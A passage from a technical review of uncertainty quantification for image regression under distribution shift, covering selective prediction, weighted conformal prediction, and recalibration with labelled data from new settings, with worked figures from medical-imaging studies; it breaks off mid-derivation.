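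Users can't measure the gap beforehand, because that requires true values for the new images, and checks on old data may not reveal a problem. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, researchers calibrated a street-side air-pollution sensor on data from before December and then used it through the winter. On held-out hours from the earlier period, the 95% intervals of all four methods they followed had coverage between 93% and 97%. From December to March, an ensemble's monthly coverage was only 77% to 84%, and they needed reference measurements from those months to detect the drop. Barber and colleagues consider it an important open question whether a method could determine from the data themselves if coverage is likely to hold.

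## Can a model recognise unfamiliar images and decline to answer?

Users who can't tell whether coverage will hold across a whole set of new images may still be able to pick out the images a model is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, a model answers only if an uncertainty score $\kappa(x)$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, and a person deals with the other images. The prediction rate is the share of test images that the model answers:

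$$\text{prediction rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\kappa(x_i)\le\tau\}$$

Gustafsson and colleagues combined their Gaussian model with three such scores. The scores determine which images get a prediction interval but don't change the intervals themselves, so coverage is calculated only over the images that get one.

### Three scores and a threshold

Two of the scores measure how unusual an image looks to the network. After training, the researchers run the network on every training image and save the 512-number feature vectors $g(x)$. They then describe this cloud of vectors with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of four bell curves in 512 dimensions:

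$$p(g) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j\,\mathcal{N}(g;\,m_j, S_j)$$

Each curve has a weight $w_j$, a centre $m_j$ and a covariance matrix $S_j$, which records how the 512 numbers vary together. A new image gets a high uncertainty score if the density $p(g(x))$ is low.

The nearest-neighbour score, which needs no such description, is the average distance from the new feature vector to the ten closest training vectors. The researchers used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical.

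The third score, which serves as a baseline, is the variance that the Gaussian model predicts anyway.

For each score, the threshold is the level that 95% of validation images stay below, so the model declines about 5% of images even without a shift. Users can apply the threshold, and notice when the prediction rate drops well below 95%, without knowing the true values for the new images.

### Synthetic and real images

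The table gives coverage on the answered images, in percent, with the prediction rate in brackets.

| Dataset | All images answered | Mixture density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54 | 89 (54) | 86 (57) | 69 (69) |
| Cells-Gap | 66 | 89 (49) | 87 (54) | 65 (97) |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62 | 90 (66) | 86 (70) | 65 (92) |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69 | 91 (65) | 91 (67) | 69 (98) |
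| Heart | 73 | 75 (71) | 74 (91) | 75 (69) |
| Aerial | 70 | 77 (65) | 65 (84) | 73 (71) |
| Skin | 80 | 82 (85) | 81 (93) | 80 (78) |
| Tissue | 59 | 60 (91) | 61 (85) | 59 (100) |
| Wealth | 84 | 85 (94) | 85 (93) | 85 (93) |

On the synthetic datasets, using the mixture density to decline images restores coverage almost completely. On the real datasets, it raises coverage by at most seven percentage points, even where the model declines about a third of the images. The same contrast appears with 80% and 95% intervals.

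### Why predicted variance is a poor score

The model already uses its predicted variance to set the interval's length, so an image with high variance gets a long interval, which may well contain the true value even when the prediction has a large error. Declining such images removes many intervals that contain the true value along with those that miss it.

Declining images can lower coverage on those that remain. When Gustafsson and colleagues declined the images on which the benchmark's ensemble of five Gaussian networks disagreed most, coverage on the remaining heart images fell from 80% to 76%. The published totals imply that about 87% of the intervals for the declined heart images contained the true value. For images used to predict wealth, coverage fell from 87% to 85%, and about 97% of the intervals for the declined images contained the true value.

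Rubi and Katz found the same problem without any deliberate shift, on 18 tabular rather than image datasets. For two kinds of failure, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a longer interval than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5. The median was 0.72 for large errors where the interval still contained the true value, but only 0.38 for intervals that missed it. Long intervals missed less often than short ones, so a model that declines to answer when its interval is long keeps the intervals that are more likely to miss.

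### What the mixture density removes

In the synthetic datasets, the declined images are roughly those with values that never occurred in training. On Cells and ChairAngle, which have no shift, the mixture density passes 95% and 97% of the test images, respectively. If it passed images with familiar values at these rates and declined all others, the prediction rates would be as follows.

| Dataset | Expected prediction rate | Actual prediction rate |
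|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 48% | 54% |
| Cells-Gap | 47% | 49% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 65% | 66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 65% | 65% |

The extra 6 points on Cells-Tails correspond to about 12 of the 100 missing counts. These are probably the six nearest to each end of the training range, since an image with 48 cells looks much like one with 51. The model's intervals extend almost 8 cells on each side of the prediction, so they can still contain the true count for many of these images.

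This selection works because images with unseen values have unusual features and usually large errors. Their features are unusual because the network has learned features that reflect the value. Once the model declines these images, the rest are close to a test set without a shift.

On real images, unusual features and large errors coincide much less. If $C$ is the coverage on all images, $C_a$ the coverage on the answered images and $r$ the prediction rate, then coverage on the declined images would have been

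$$C_d = \frac{C - r\,C_a}{1-r}$$

The next table applies this formula to the published averages for the mixture density. It also shows the share of images that a perfect filter would need to decline to reach 90% coverage. A perfect filter declines only images whose intervals miss the true value.

| Dataset | Coverage on answered images | Estimated coverage on declined images | Declined | Declined by a perfect filter |
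|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 89% | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Heart | 75% | 68% | 29% | 19% |
| Aerial | 77% | 57% | 35% | 22% |
| Skin | 82% | 66% | 15% | 11% |
| Tissue | 60% | 52% | 9% | 35% |
| Wealth | 85% | 76% | 6% | 6% |

For hearts, aerial squares and skin lesions, the model declines more images than a perfect filter would, and most of the declined intervals contained the true value. Out of 1,000 heart images, it declines 292 and avoids 94 misses, while declining 292 at random would avoid 79. For tissue, it declines far too few images to repair coverage, regardless of which ones it declines.

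### Possible explanations for the contrast

Gustafsson and colleagues leave the cause open, but one likely reason is the design of the test sets. In the synthetic datasets, half or more of the test images come from the range of values used in training, so the model can accept those and decline the rest. In the skin and aerial test sets, every image comes from a new place, so a filter that detected this perfectly would decline them all. A useful filter would have to sort the new images by how wrong their intervals are, which neither the mixture density nor the neighbour distance measures.

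The features can also lack the information that would reveal an error. The network calculates both its prediction and its interval from the feature vector. If a new image has the same vector as a training image but a different true value, the prediction will be wrong and a score based on the vector will not detect the error. For example, a pale stain might hide the edges of nuclei, so that the vector resembles that of tissue with fewer nuclei.

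Research on classification supports this explanation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distance in feature space would identify dogs as unfamiliar. The distance measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. Training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily.

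They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs to tell them apart. Developers could not build such a classifier in practice, because they don't have the unfamiliar images beforehand. Even with access to those images, the classifier could not cleanly separate the more challenging sets.

A feature vector can also be unusual in ways that don't matter. Li and colleagues improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the new images. But the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others. In regression, an image could likewise be far from the training images in directions that hardly affect the predicted number, and the model would decline it unnecessarily.

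Gustafsson and colleagues also suggest that real images may need a better model of which images are probable. Four bell curves are a crude model, and the skin dataset has only 6,592 training images from which to estimate four covariance matrices, each with about 131,000 distinct entries. But a better model would still measure how unusual an image is rather than how wrong its interval is. Li and colleagues argue that generative models, which learn the distribution of the images directly, also have fundamental limitations as detectors.

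### Variations on the scores

The benchmark's additional experiments give only limited support to the idea that a better density model would help. Gustafsson and colleagues tried two and eight bell curves instead of four, and 5 and 20 neighbours instead of 10. They also tried straight-line distance and spectral normalisation, which constrains the network's layers and is meant to make distances between feature vectors more meaningful. None of these changes helped consistently. On heart images, using eight bell curves lowered the prediction rate from 71% to 66% and left coverage at 75%.

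Using straight-line distance improved the neighbour score enough to match the mixture density on the synthetic tail datasets, with coverage of about 90% on both. Cosine distance ignores the length of a feature vector, which may carry some information about the count or angle.

The aerial images are an exception among the real datasets. Coverage rose to 85% at a prediction rate of 62% with eight bell curves, and to 82% at a rate of 64% with straight-line distance to neighbours. With cosine distance, coverage was only 65%, lower than with no filter. These differences are large, but a developer could not have known which variation to choose without true values from West Tyrol. Eight bell curves gave no similar gain on any other real dataset.

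Ensembles didn't remove the contrast either. When the researchers averaged the density scores of five Gaussian networks, coverage rose from 81% to 85% on aerial images but stayed at 80% on heart images, where the ensemble declined 35% of them.

### Training a model to decline

If unusual features are a poor guide to errors, developers can instead train a network to predict its own failures. Rubi and Katz's network, SelPI, outputs an interval, a point estimate inside it and two acceptance scores. They train one score on the interval's failures and the other on errors in the point estimate. The network answers only if both scores are high enough. Developers choose a target acceptance rate for training, then use validation data to set the score thresholds.

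On the 18 tabular datasets, the score trained on interval failures had a median result of 0.79 for identifying misses, compared with 0.38 for interval length and 0.58 to 0.59 for disagreement within an ensemble. When about 70% of predictions were accepted, the accepted 95% intervals missed 5.4% of the true values, compared with 11.3% when the same network's intervals were selected by length.

The evidence about shift is weaker. For each dataset, Rubi and Katz found the input variable most closely related to the errors and treated the top fifth of its values as a shifted group. In that group, the share of cases SelPI declined to answer rose by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a rule based on interval length. But they used the errors to choose the group, so it was likely to contain hard cases. They also did not run this test on images.

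Even the acceptance rate can be hard to control, as the thresholds that transferred poorly to the 200 hand X-rays show.

| Target acceptance rate | Actual acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 68% |
| 70% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 0% |

The small test set, which Rubi and Katz blame, can't fully explain the low acceptance rate. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error with 200 independent images would be about 2 percentage points, but the observed rate was 22 points below 90%. The validation and test X-rays may have differed, or the acceptance scores may have fitted the validation images too closely.

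The acceptance rate was almost exactly on target for a much larger collection of about 172,000 face photographs, from which the network estimates a person's age. However, the learned score was hardly better than interval length at selecting images, closing only 8% of the gap between selection by length and perfect selection, as measured by the Winkler score. SelectiveNet, an older method that gives no intervals, had an average error of 6.3 years at a 70% acceptance rate, compared with 7.8.

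SelPI has no coverage guarantee for the cases it accepts, because an accepted test case is not exchangeable with a validation set that includes declined cases. Developers could restore the guarantee by using only accepted validation cases to set interval lengths, if they fix the acceptance rule beforehand. The guarantee would then hold for new cases from the same source, but not under a distribution shift.

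In classification, too, how a model ranks its cases matters more than the scale of its scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that answers all the cases it gets right before any it gets wrong. Rescaling the confidence scores without reordering them does not change which cases a model answers at a given prediction rate. The conformal adjustment has the same limitation in regression, because it leaves the intervals in the same order of length.

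Rabanser and Papernot also tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from another hospital. Accuracy fell further below the ideal under these shifts, and the gap grew as the corruption became more severe. When the classifiers declined to answer some cases, the cases they still answered were no longer reliably the easy ones.

### How low a prediction rate is tolerable

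Across the five selective methods in Gustafsson and colleagues' study, every improvement in average calibration came with a lower average prediction rate (the share of images the model answers). They think many medical applications would tolerate even a very low prediction rate, as long as the predictions the model does make stay calibrated. They consider the trade-off less clear where errors do little harm.

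How useful it is to decline depends on what happens to the declined images. If a pathologist can measure them by hand, a model that makes reliable predictions for 54% of the images still saves about half of the work. On a wealth map, the declined images might come from the regions that have no survey and most need a prediction. Patients whose images are declined may also differ from the others, so an average over the remaining images could misrepresent the hospital's population.

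A model that declines most cases can still be poorly calibrated on the ones it answers. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, one method, which combined conformalised quantile regression with weights for the validation cases, could decline by returning an infinitely long interval. Under the severe shifts it declined 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five datasets whose test cases lay outside the training range. Across all the cases it answered, its 95% intervals had nearly the right coverage, but they covered only 67% of the few concrete samples it answered. The researchers recommend always reporting coverage together with the share of cases declined and the number answered.

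The share of images the model answers also limits how well a hospital can check it. If the hospital measures 200 new images by hand and the model answers 15% of them, only 30 can be used to estimate coverage. The standard error at 90% coverage is then about 5.5 percentage points, so the hospital could easily mistake 80% coverage for 90%.

A high prediction rate can also be misleading. The mixture density passed 91% of the images from the new tissue collection, close to the 95% expected without a shift, but the intervals for those images missed the true value 40% of the time.

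## Can data from the new setting restore coverage?

Selective prediction changes which images get an interval, but not the intervals themselves. Developers who have some data from the new setting can instead adjust the intervals. Every scan a hospital takes once it starts using a model is an unlabelled image from the new setting. True values are harder to get, because someone has to outline the tumours or survey the villages. Developers can use unlabelled images to correct the intervals if they make strong assumptions about the shift. With a modest number of labelled images, they can drop most of those assumptions.

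### Weighting the old validation images

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed weighted conformal prediction. It keeps the errors from the old validation images, but lets images that resemble the new ones count for more. Each image's weight is its density ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

To see why this works, imagine a shuffled list of the $n$ validation cases and the test case, with nothing to mark which one is the test case. Without a shift, all $n+1$ cases are equally likely to be the test case, which gives the ordinary conformal guarantee. Under covariate shift, if case $i$ is the test case, the probability density of the whole list is

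$$w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1} p_{\text{train}}(x_j)\,p(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The product is the same whichever case is the test case, so only the factor $w(x_i)$ matters. The probability that case $i$ is the test case is therefore

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}$$

If an image is three times as common in the new setting as in the old one, it is three times as likely to be the test case as an image that is equally common in both. The relation between image and value cancels out of the formula only because covariate shift leaves it unchanged.

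For a 90% interval, developers sort the validation scores and add up their probabilities $p_i$, starting with the smallest score, until the sum reaches 0.9. The score at that point is the margin they add to the interval. The test image's probability doesn't count towards the sum, because its score is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. If the test image's weight is more than a ninth of the validation images' total weight, the sum never reaches 0.9 and the interval is infinitely long.

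Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases with known weights. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting by the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases then determined the margin. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

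$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

This effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one case has nearly all the weight.

### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Nobody knows the density ratio for real images, but developers can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. This takes no true values. Let $\eta(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that image $x$ is new, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of old and new images in its training set. By Bayes' rule, as *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out,

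$$w(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

The first fraction is the same for every image, so it cancels when developers calculate the probabilities $p_i$.

This approach is hard to apply directly to 3D medical scans. Each scan contains millions of numbers, so a classifier trained on them would need many examples and a lot of computing time. In *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024) instead trained a simple logistic regression on a 64-number feature vector from the network that outlines the tumour. They kept $\eta(x)$ between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights.

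### Tumour volumes and a changed mix of patients

Lambert and colleagues estimated the volumes of three parts of a brain tumour: dead tissue, swelling, and the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. Their network draws a narrow, a middle and a generous outline of each part. The volumes inside the narrow and generous outlines are the lower and upper ends of the starting interval.

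They created the shift by changing the mix of two tumour types. In the original data, 30% of patients had a glioblastoma and 70% a meningioma, compared with 82% and 18% in the new data. The density ratio is then each tumour type's new share divided by its original share, about 0.82/0.30 = 2.7 for a glioblastoma and 0.18/0.70 = 0.26 for a meningioma. A classifier given only the tumour type would produce the same weights. With equal numbers of old and new scans, 73% of the glioblastoma scans would be new, which gives odds of 0.73/0.27 = 2.7.

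The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the new patients, in percent, and the average interval length in millilitres. The averages are over 250 trials with different validation scans.

| Tumour part | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted by tumour type | Coverage, weighted by features | Length, unweighted | Length, weighted by tumour type | Length, weighted by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
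| Dead tissue | 80.2 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Swelling | 80.6 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Contrast-enhancing part | 81.3 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The unweighted intervals fail because glioblastomas are harder to measure. If coverage within each tumour type was the same in the old and new data, the published averages imply that these intervals contained the true volume for about 77% of glioblastomas and 96% of meningiomas. Weighting by features recovers between half and nine tenths of the lost coverage but makes the intervals 23% to 100% longer.

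Coverage of the contrast-enhancing part stayed at 87% after weighting by tumour type, even though weighting should have restored it fully because only the mix of types had changed. One possible reason is that all 250 trials drew their validation scans from the same pool, which contained only about 150 glioblastomas. If those happened to be slightly easier than the 873 in the new data, no weighting could reveal the difference.

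Each trial used 250 validation scans, of which about 75 were glioblastomas with a weight of 2.7 and 175 were meningiomas with a weight of 0.26. The weights add up to 250 and their squares to about 569, so the effective sample size is 250²/569, or about 110. The standard deviation of coverage between validation sets would then be about 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.9. This suggests that about 110 scans with known volumes from the new hospital would make the intervals as stable as 250 weighted scans from the old one, without any assumption about the shift.

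Cheung and colleagues tried similar corrections for their prediction intervals for lesion area. They based the weights on known class proportions, the network's features, or how sensitive the predicted area is to those features. They report that weighting restored the target coverage. But the shifts they tested, like those in the tumour study, changed only the proportions of familiar kinds of image.

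### A test across institutions

Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, tested a more realistic shift, with 66 brain scans for setting the intervals and 73 test scans from other institutions. Their method estimates weights with a classifier and calculates separate margins for the lower and upper ends of each tumour part's interval. It aims for at most 5% of true volumes to fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. A network that usually outlines too much swelling then needs a long margin only at the lower end. The method also multiplies each margin by a factor of at least 1, which depends on how much too large or too small the network's outlines of that part are on 30 further scans.

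The table gives coverage in percent, followed by the average length in millilitres in brackets.

| Method | Dead tissue | Swelling | Contrast-enhancing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 84.9 (4.2) | 78.1 (21.5) | 97.3 (6.8) |
| Weighted, equal margins | 90.4 (3.9) | 86.3 (19.2) | 100.0 (5.9) |
| Weighted, separate margins | 87.7 (2.8) | 84.9 (12.5) | 89.0 (4.8) |
| Weighted, separate margins with factors | 90.4 (3.6) | 90.4 (16.8) | 90.4 (5.1) |

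For each tumour part, the full method covered 66 of the 73 true volumes. That is as close to 90% as 73 patients allow, but the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 81% to 96%. For dead tissue, the last two rows differ by two patients. The study used a single split of the data, and Alijani and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the factors are necessary.

The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. Weighting raised coverage for all three parts but made the intervals shorter on average, and adding a smaller margin to every interval could only lower coverage. Because the margin depends slightly on each test scan's own weight, both results could hold if the longer intervals went to scans whose true values would otherwise have been missed. A replication with more patients would make this result easier to trust.

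On computer-generated CT scans with an artificial shift, the full method covered 90% to 91% of the true volumes for the liver, kidneys and spleen, compared with 84% to 98% for weighted intervals with equal margins. This test had 100 scans, so the uncertainty is only slightly smaller. The method's guarantee assumes that the weights use the true density ratio. For the brain scans, the weights came from a logistic regression on 256 features fitted to only 139 scans, so the guarantee holds approximately at best.

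### Where weighting fails

The guarantee that Tibshirani and colleagues proved holds only if every kind of image in the new setting could also occur in the old one. Cells-Tails violates this condition because it includes counts that never occur in the old setting, so the correct weighted interval for an image with such a count is infinitely long. That interval is sure to contain the true count, but it is no more useful than making no prediction. The weighted method in the engineering benchmark had the same problem with nearly all cases beyond the training range.

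Limiting the weights can hide the problem. Suppose a perfect classifier compares 2,000 old images from Cells-Tails with 2,000 new ones, and the developers limit $\eta(x)$ to 0.99. Each old image gets a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1,000. A new image with 20 cells gets a weight of 99, just below the 111 that would make its interval infinite. The interval is therefore finite, and its length comes from the 99th percentile of the errors on the old images, which have 51 to 150 cells. Those errors are small, so the interval would probably miss the true count. More generally, weights only change which of the old errors sets the margin, so a finite margin cannot exceed the largest old error.

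*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes a safer way to limit weights, which is to cap them at a chosen maximum and aim for slightly higher coverage to compensate. The increase needed depends on how much of the new distribution the capped weights leave out. If they leave out 3%, coverage can fall by at most three percentage points, so aiming for 93% is enough to keep it at 90%. On Cells-Tails they leave out at least half, and no target below 100% could make up for that.

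Poor overlap also makes the weights hard to estimate. According to *KMM-CP*, classifier weights can vary wildly when few old images resemble the new ones. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights so that the weighted old images and the new images have the same average features under a kernel. The lens researchers reduced the same discrepancy by retraining their networks, whereas kernel mean matching leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the weights on the old images.

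Images from two hospitals may hardly overlap, even when the difference is harmless. The imaginary microscope that adds a coloured border to every image doesn't harm ordinary intervals if the network ignores the border. But a classifier that uses the border can separate old images from new ones perfectly, so weighted intervals would be infinitely long. Real tissue slides could cause a similar problem, since researchers can identify the hospital of origin almost perfectly from the stained image.

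Developers can avoid this by calculating weights from a few characteristics, such as tumour type, rather than the whole image. The derivation still works as long as the errors for each tumour type have the same distribution in both settings. This is plausible if only the mix of patients has changed, but a poor assumption if the scanner has changed too.

Weighting can't correct concept shift. If the new hospital's annotators include the swollen rim in a tumour outline and the images are otherwise the same, every density ratio is 1 and the intervals don't change. The dimmer microscope that misses faint cells is a worse case. If images with 80 visible dots have become common, an old image with 80 dots will get a large weight, although its error is a poor guide to the errors on new images. Barber and colleagues stress that correct coverage requires both an unchanged relation from input to output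 and a density ratio that is known or well approximated. Unlabelled images provide no test of the first condition.

### Label shift and other kinds of change

Under label shift, the same derivation works with weights that depend on the true value, $w(y) = p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), who developed it for classification. The test case's weight depends on its unknown value, so developers have to check each candidate value separately and keep those whose score is small enough.

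They also have to estimate how common each value is in the new setting without observing any of those values. With two categories this is simple. Suppose a model classifies 80% of large tumours and 10% of small ones as large, and it classifies 45% of all tumours at the new hospital as large. If the true share of large tumours there is $s$, then $0.8s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.45$, so $s$ is 50%. If the share was 20% at the old hospital, large tumours get a weight of $50/20 = 2.5$ and small ones get a weight of $50/80 = 0.625$.

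For a continuous value, developers could divide the range into bins and solve the same kind of equation for all of them together. But predictions often fall in a neighbouring bin, so narrow bins make the estimated shares very noisy, while wide bins treat different values as equally common. The calculation also assumes that the model mistakes one bin for another at the same rates as before, and a new scanner could easily change those rates.

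Correia and Louizos propose a method that doesn't require specifying the kind of shift. It weights the old scores to bring their distribution closer to that of the new ones. The true score of an unlabelled image is unknown, but in classification it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible answers. The method uses the distributions of these lowest and highest scores to calculate an upper limit on the lost coverage, then adjusts the weights to minimise that limit. A second version replaces the lowest and highest scores with those of an answer drawn from the model's probabilities and one drawn at random.

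For regression, they divided the range of values into 50 bins and treated each bin as a possible answer. On an artificial task with 300 labelled old cases and 300 unlabelled new ones, both versions improved coverage considerably in most simulations, though coverage tended slightly to exceed the target. Weights from an estimated density ratio worked about as well on this task, with a slight tendency to fall short.

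The difference was clearer on image classification. The table shows percent coverage, against a 90% target, for wildlife photographs with a natural shift and for ordinary photographs that researchers had corrupted.

| Weights | Wildlife | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 79 | 30 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80 | 84 | 48 |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85 | 93 | 75 |
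| Optimal transport, model and random answers | 88 | 95 | 84 |

Under severe corruption, the last method produced sets averaging 266 of the 1,000 possible answers, and even ideal weights would have needed 339 to reach 90% coverage. Restoring coverage for a model that has stopped working therefore doesn't make its answers informative. Correia and Louizos also warn that their weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so developers should check for shift first. These results may not carry over to regression, because regression errors have no upper limit, unlike a classifier's score, which can't exceed 1.

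In *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address regression when both the inputs and the values to be predicted shift. They train one reversible function to make new inputs look like old ones and another to convert new values to the old scale. For a new input, they build the interval on the old scale and convert it back. For example, if the new annotators' outlines were 17% larger, an interval from 900 to 1,100 pixels would become 1,053 to 1,287. But training compares inputs and values jointly, so it needs representative cases from the new setting with known values. Their nine datasets include sales, traffic and epidemics, and the method has not yet been shown to work on images.

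Some methods combine data from the old and new settings. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) considers the case where both the inputs and their relation to the output change. Its method weights each old case by the density ratio and gives each new case a weight of 1.

### Calibrating on labelled images from the new setting

If a hospital has enough labelled images of its own, it can ignore the old validation set and calculate the margin from the model's errors on those images. A random sample of its patients is exchangeable with its next patient, so the ordinary guarantee holds again. The new errors already reflect any changes in the scanner, the patients or the annotators' rules, and the guarantee holds however bad the model is.

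The hospital needs at least nine labelled images for 90% intervals. The table shows how much coverage varies between samples of different sizes if the cases are independent.

| Labelled images | Error that sets the margin | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The largest | 9.0 points |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.9 points |

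With 50 images from the new setting, coverage will usually lie between about 82% and 98%. That range is wide, but even its low end is well above the 60% coverage of the benchmark's fixed-length intervals on hearts before contraction.

Intervals that regain coverage can still be longer than necessary. Suppose that a model's errors at the new hospital follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the true values are on average 3 higher than predicted. To contain 90% of the true values, an interval centred on the prediction must extend about 4.3 in each direction. Nearly all of the true values lie between 1 and 5 above the prediction, so the lower half of the interval contains almost none of them. If the hospital first adds 3 to every prediction, the interval needs to extend only about 1.6 in each direction.

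### Recentring with few labels

In practice the hospital has to estimate the bias from the same few images. RoBAS, the method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, decides how much of the estimated bias to remove. For an error $r$, the simpler of its two scores is

$$|r - a\,\bar r|, \qquad a = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2/n}{\bar r^{\,2}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the other errors and $\hat\sigma^2$ is their variance. The fraction compares the uncertainty in the average with the average itself. Suppose ten errors have a standard deviation of 5 cells, so $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is 2.5. If their average is 20 cells, $a$ is 0.99 and the method removes almost all of the bias. It removes 38% of the bias if the average is 2 cells, and none if the average is 1 cell.

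Subtracting the labelled images' average error and then reusing the same errors as scores would break the guarantee, because the average would include every labelled image but not the test image. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore try candidate values for the test image. For each candidate, they add its error to the list and recalculate all the scores, so they treat the test image the same way as the labelled ones.

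They tested the method on the benchmark's heart images and on photographs of faces, from which a model predicts age. Their appendix describes the heart images as MRI scans, but the sample sizes match the benchmark's ultrasound images. In both tasks, a pretrained network converted each image into features and a random forest made the prediction. They trained the heart model on images taken after contraction and the age model on people aged 18 to 50. The table gives average interval lengths, apparently in standardised units, so only their ratios are meaningful.

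| Images for calibration and testing | Labelled images | Raw errors | Fully recentred | RoBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts after contraction (familiar) | 10 | 3.64 | 3.77 | 3.72 |
| Hearts before contraction (new) | 10 | 5.89 | 5.21 | 5.37 |
| Hearts before contraction (new) | 50 | 4.69 | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Hearts before contraction (new) | 1,021 | 4.48 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Ages 18 to 50 (familiar) | 10 | 3.39 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
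| Ages over 50 (new) | 10 | 7.86 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Ages over 50 (new) | 50 | 7.72 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Ages over 50 (new) | 3,387 | 7.69 | 2.39 | 2.39 |

Coverage was between 90% and 94% for all the methods in these settings, so they differ almost entirely in interval length. With only ten labels, full recentring lengthens intervals by 4% to 7% on familiar images, and RoBAS roughly halves that increase. With 50 or more labels, the choice between the two hardly matters, but both give much shorter intervals than raw errors do if the model is biased.

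Recentring helps more when bias makes up more of the error. It shortens the age intervals by 69% but the heart intervals by only 20%. With about 1,000 labels, the recentred heart intervals are still 53% longer than those for familiar hearts, because the errors on the new images are also more spread out. To reduce that spread, a developer would need a better model, for example one retrained on some of the labelled images, with the rest kept for calibration.

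The intervals for people over 50 are shorter than those for younger people, but not necessarily more informative. A random forest predicts averages of the ages it was trained on, which went no higher than 50, so its predictions can't exceed 50. If it predicts nearly the same age for everyone over 50, the recentred interval will be nearly the same for all of them. Comparing its length with that of a single interval covering 90% of the ages over 50 would show how much the image contributes.

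With about 1,000 labels, conformalised quantile regression gave the shortest heart intervals on familiar images (2.08) but the longest on new ones (5.09). It used network features to identify which familiar hearts were hard to measure, but these features apparently helped little with the new hearts. Calibration on new images restored its coverage but couldn't correct how it varied interval length between images.

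Restoring coverage with new data depends on labelling a random sample of the cases that will need predictions. Slices from the same brain scan are not independent, so fifty slices from two scans are closer to two cases than to fifty. If doctors outline only the clearest tumours, the intervals will be too short for less clear ones. This problem may have no solution at present for galaxies, because calibrating on those with measured redshifts gives a guarantee only for galaxies that a spectrograph could have measured anyway.

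## Do other image features or uncertainty models hold up better?

Labelled images from the new setting can restore average coverage, but the network's output still determines which images get long intervals, and in the 2023 benchmark it often did so poorly. Gustafsson and colleagues used fairly small networks for that benchmark, with no more than about 21,000 training images per dataset. A larger network pretrained on millions of photographs might work better on images from a new hospital. A different way of calculating uncertainty from the same features might also help. In *Bayesian Scattering* (2026), Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues tested both ideas on the benchmark's skin, tissue and wealth datasets.

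### Gaussian processes on fixed features

Fichera and colleagues turn each image into a feature vector $g(x)$ with a method that they don't retrain, then predict the value with a Gaussian process. This model predicts similar values for images with similar feature vectors. A common measure of similarity, called a kernel, is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

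where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the training values $y$ are centred on zero, the predicted mean and variance for a new image are

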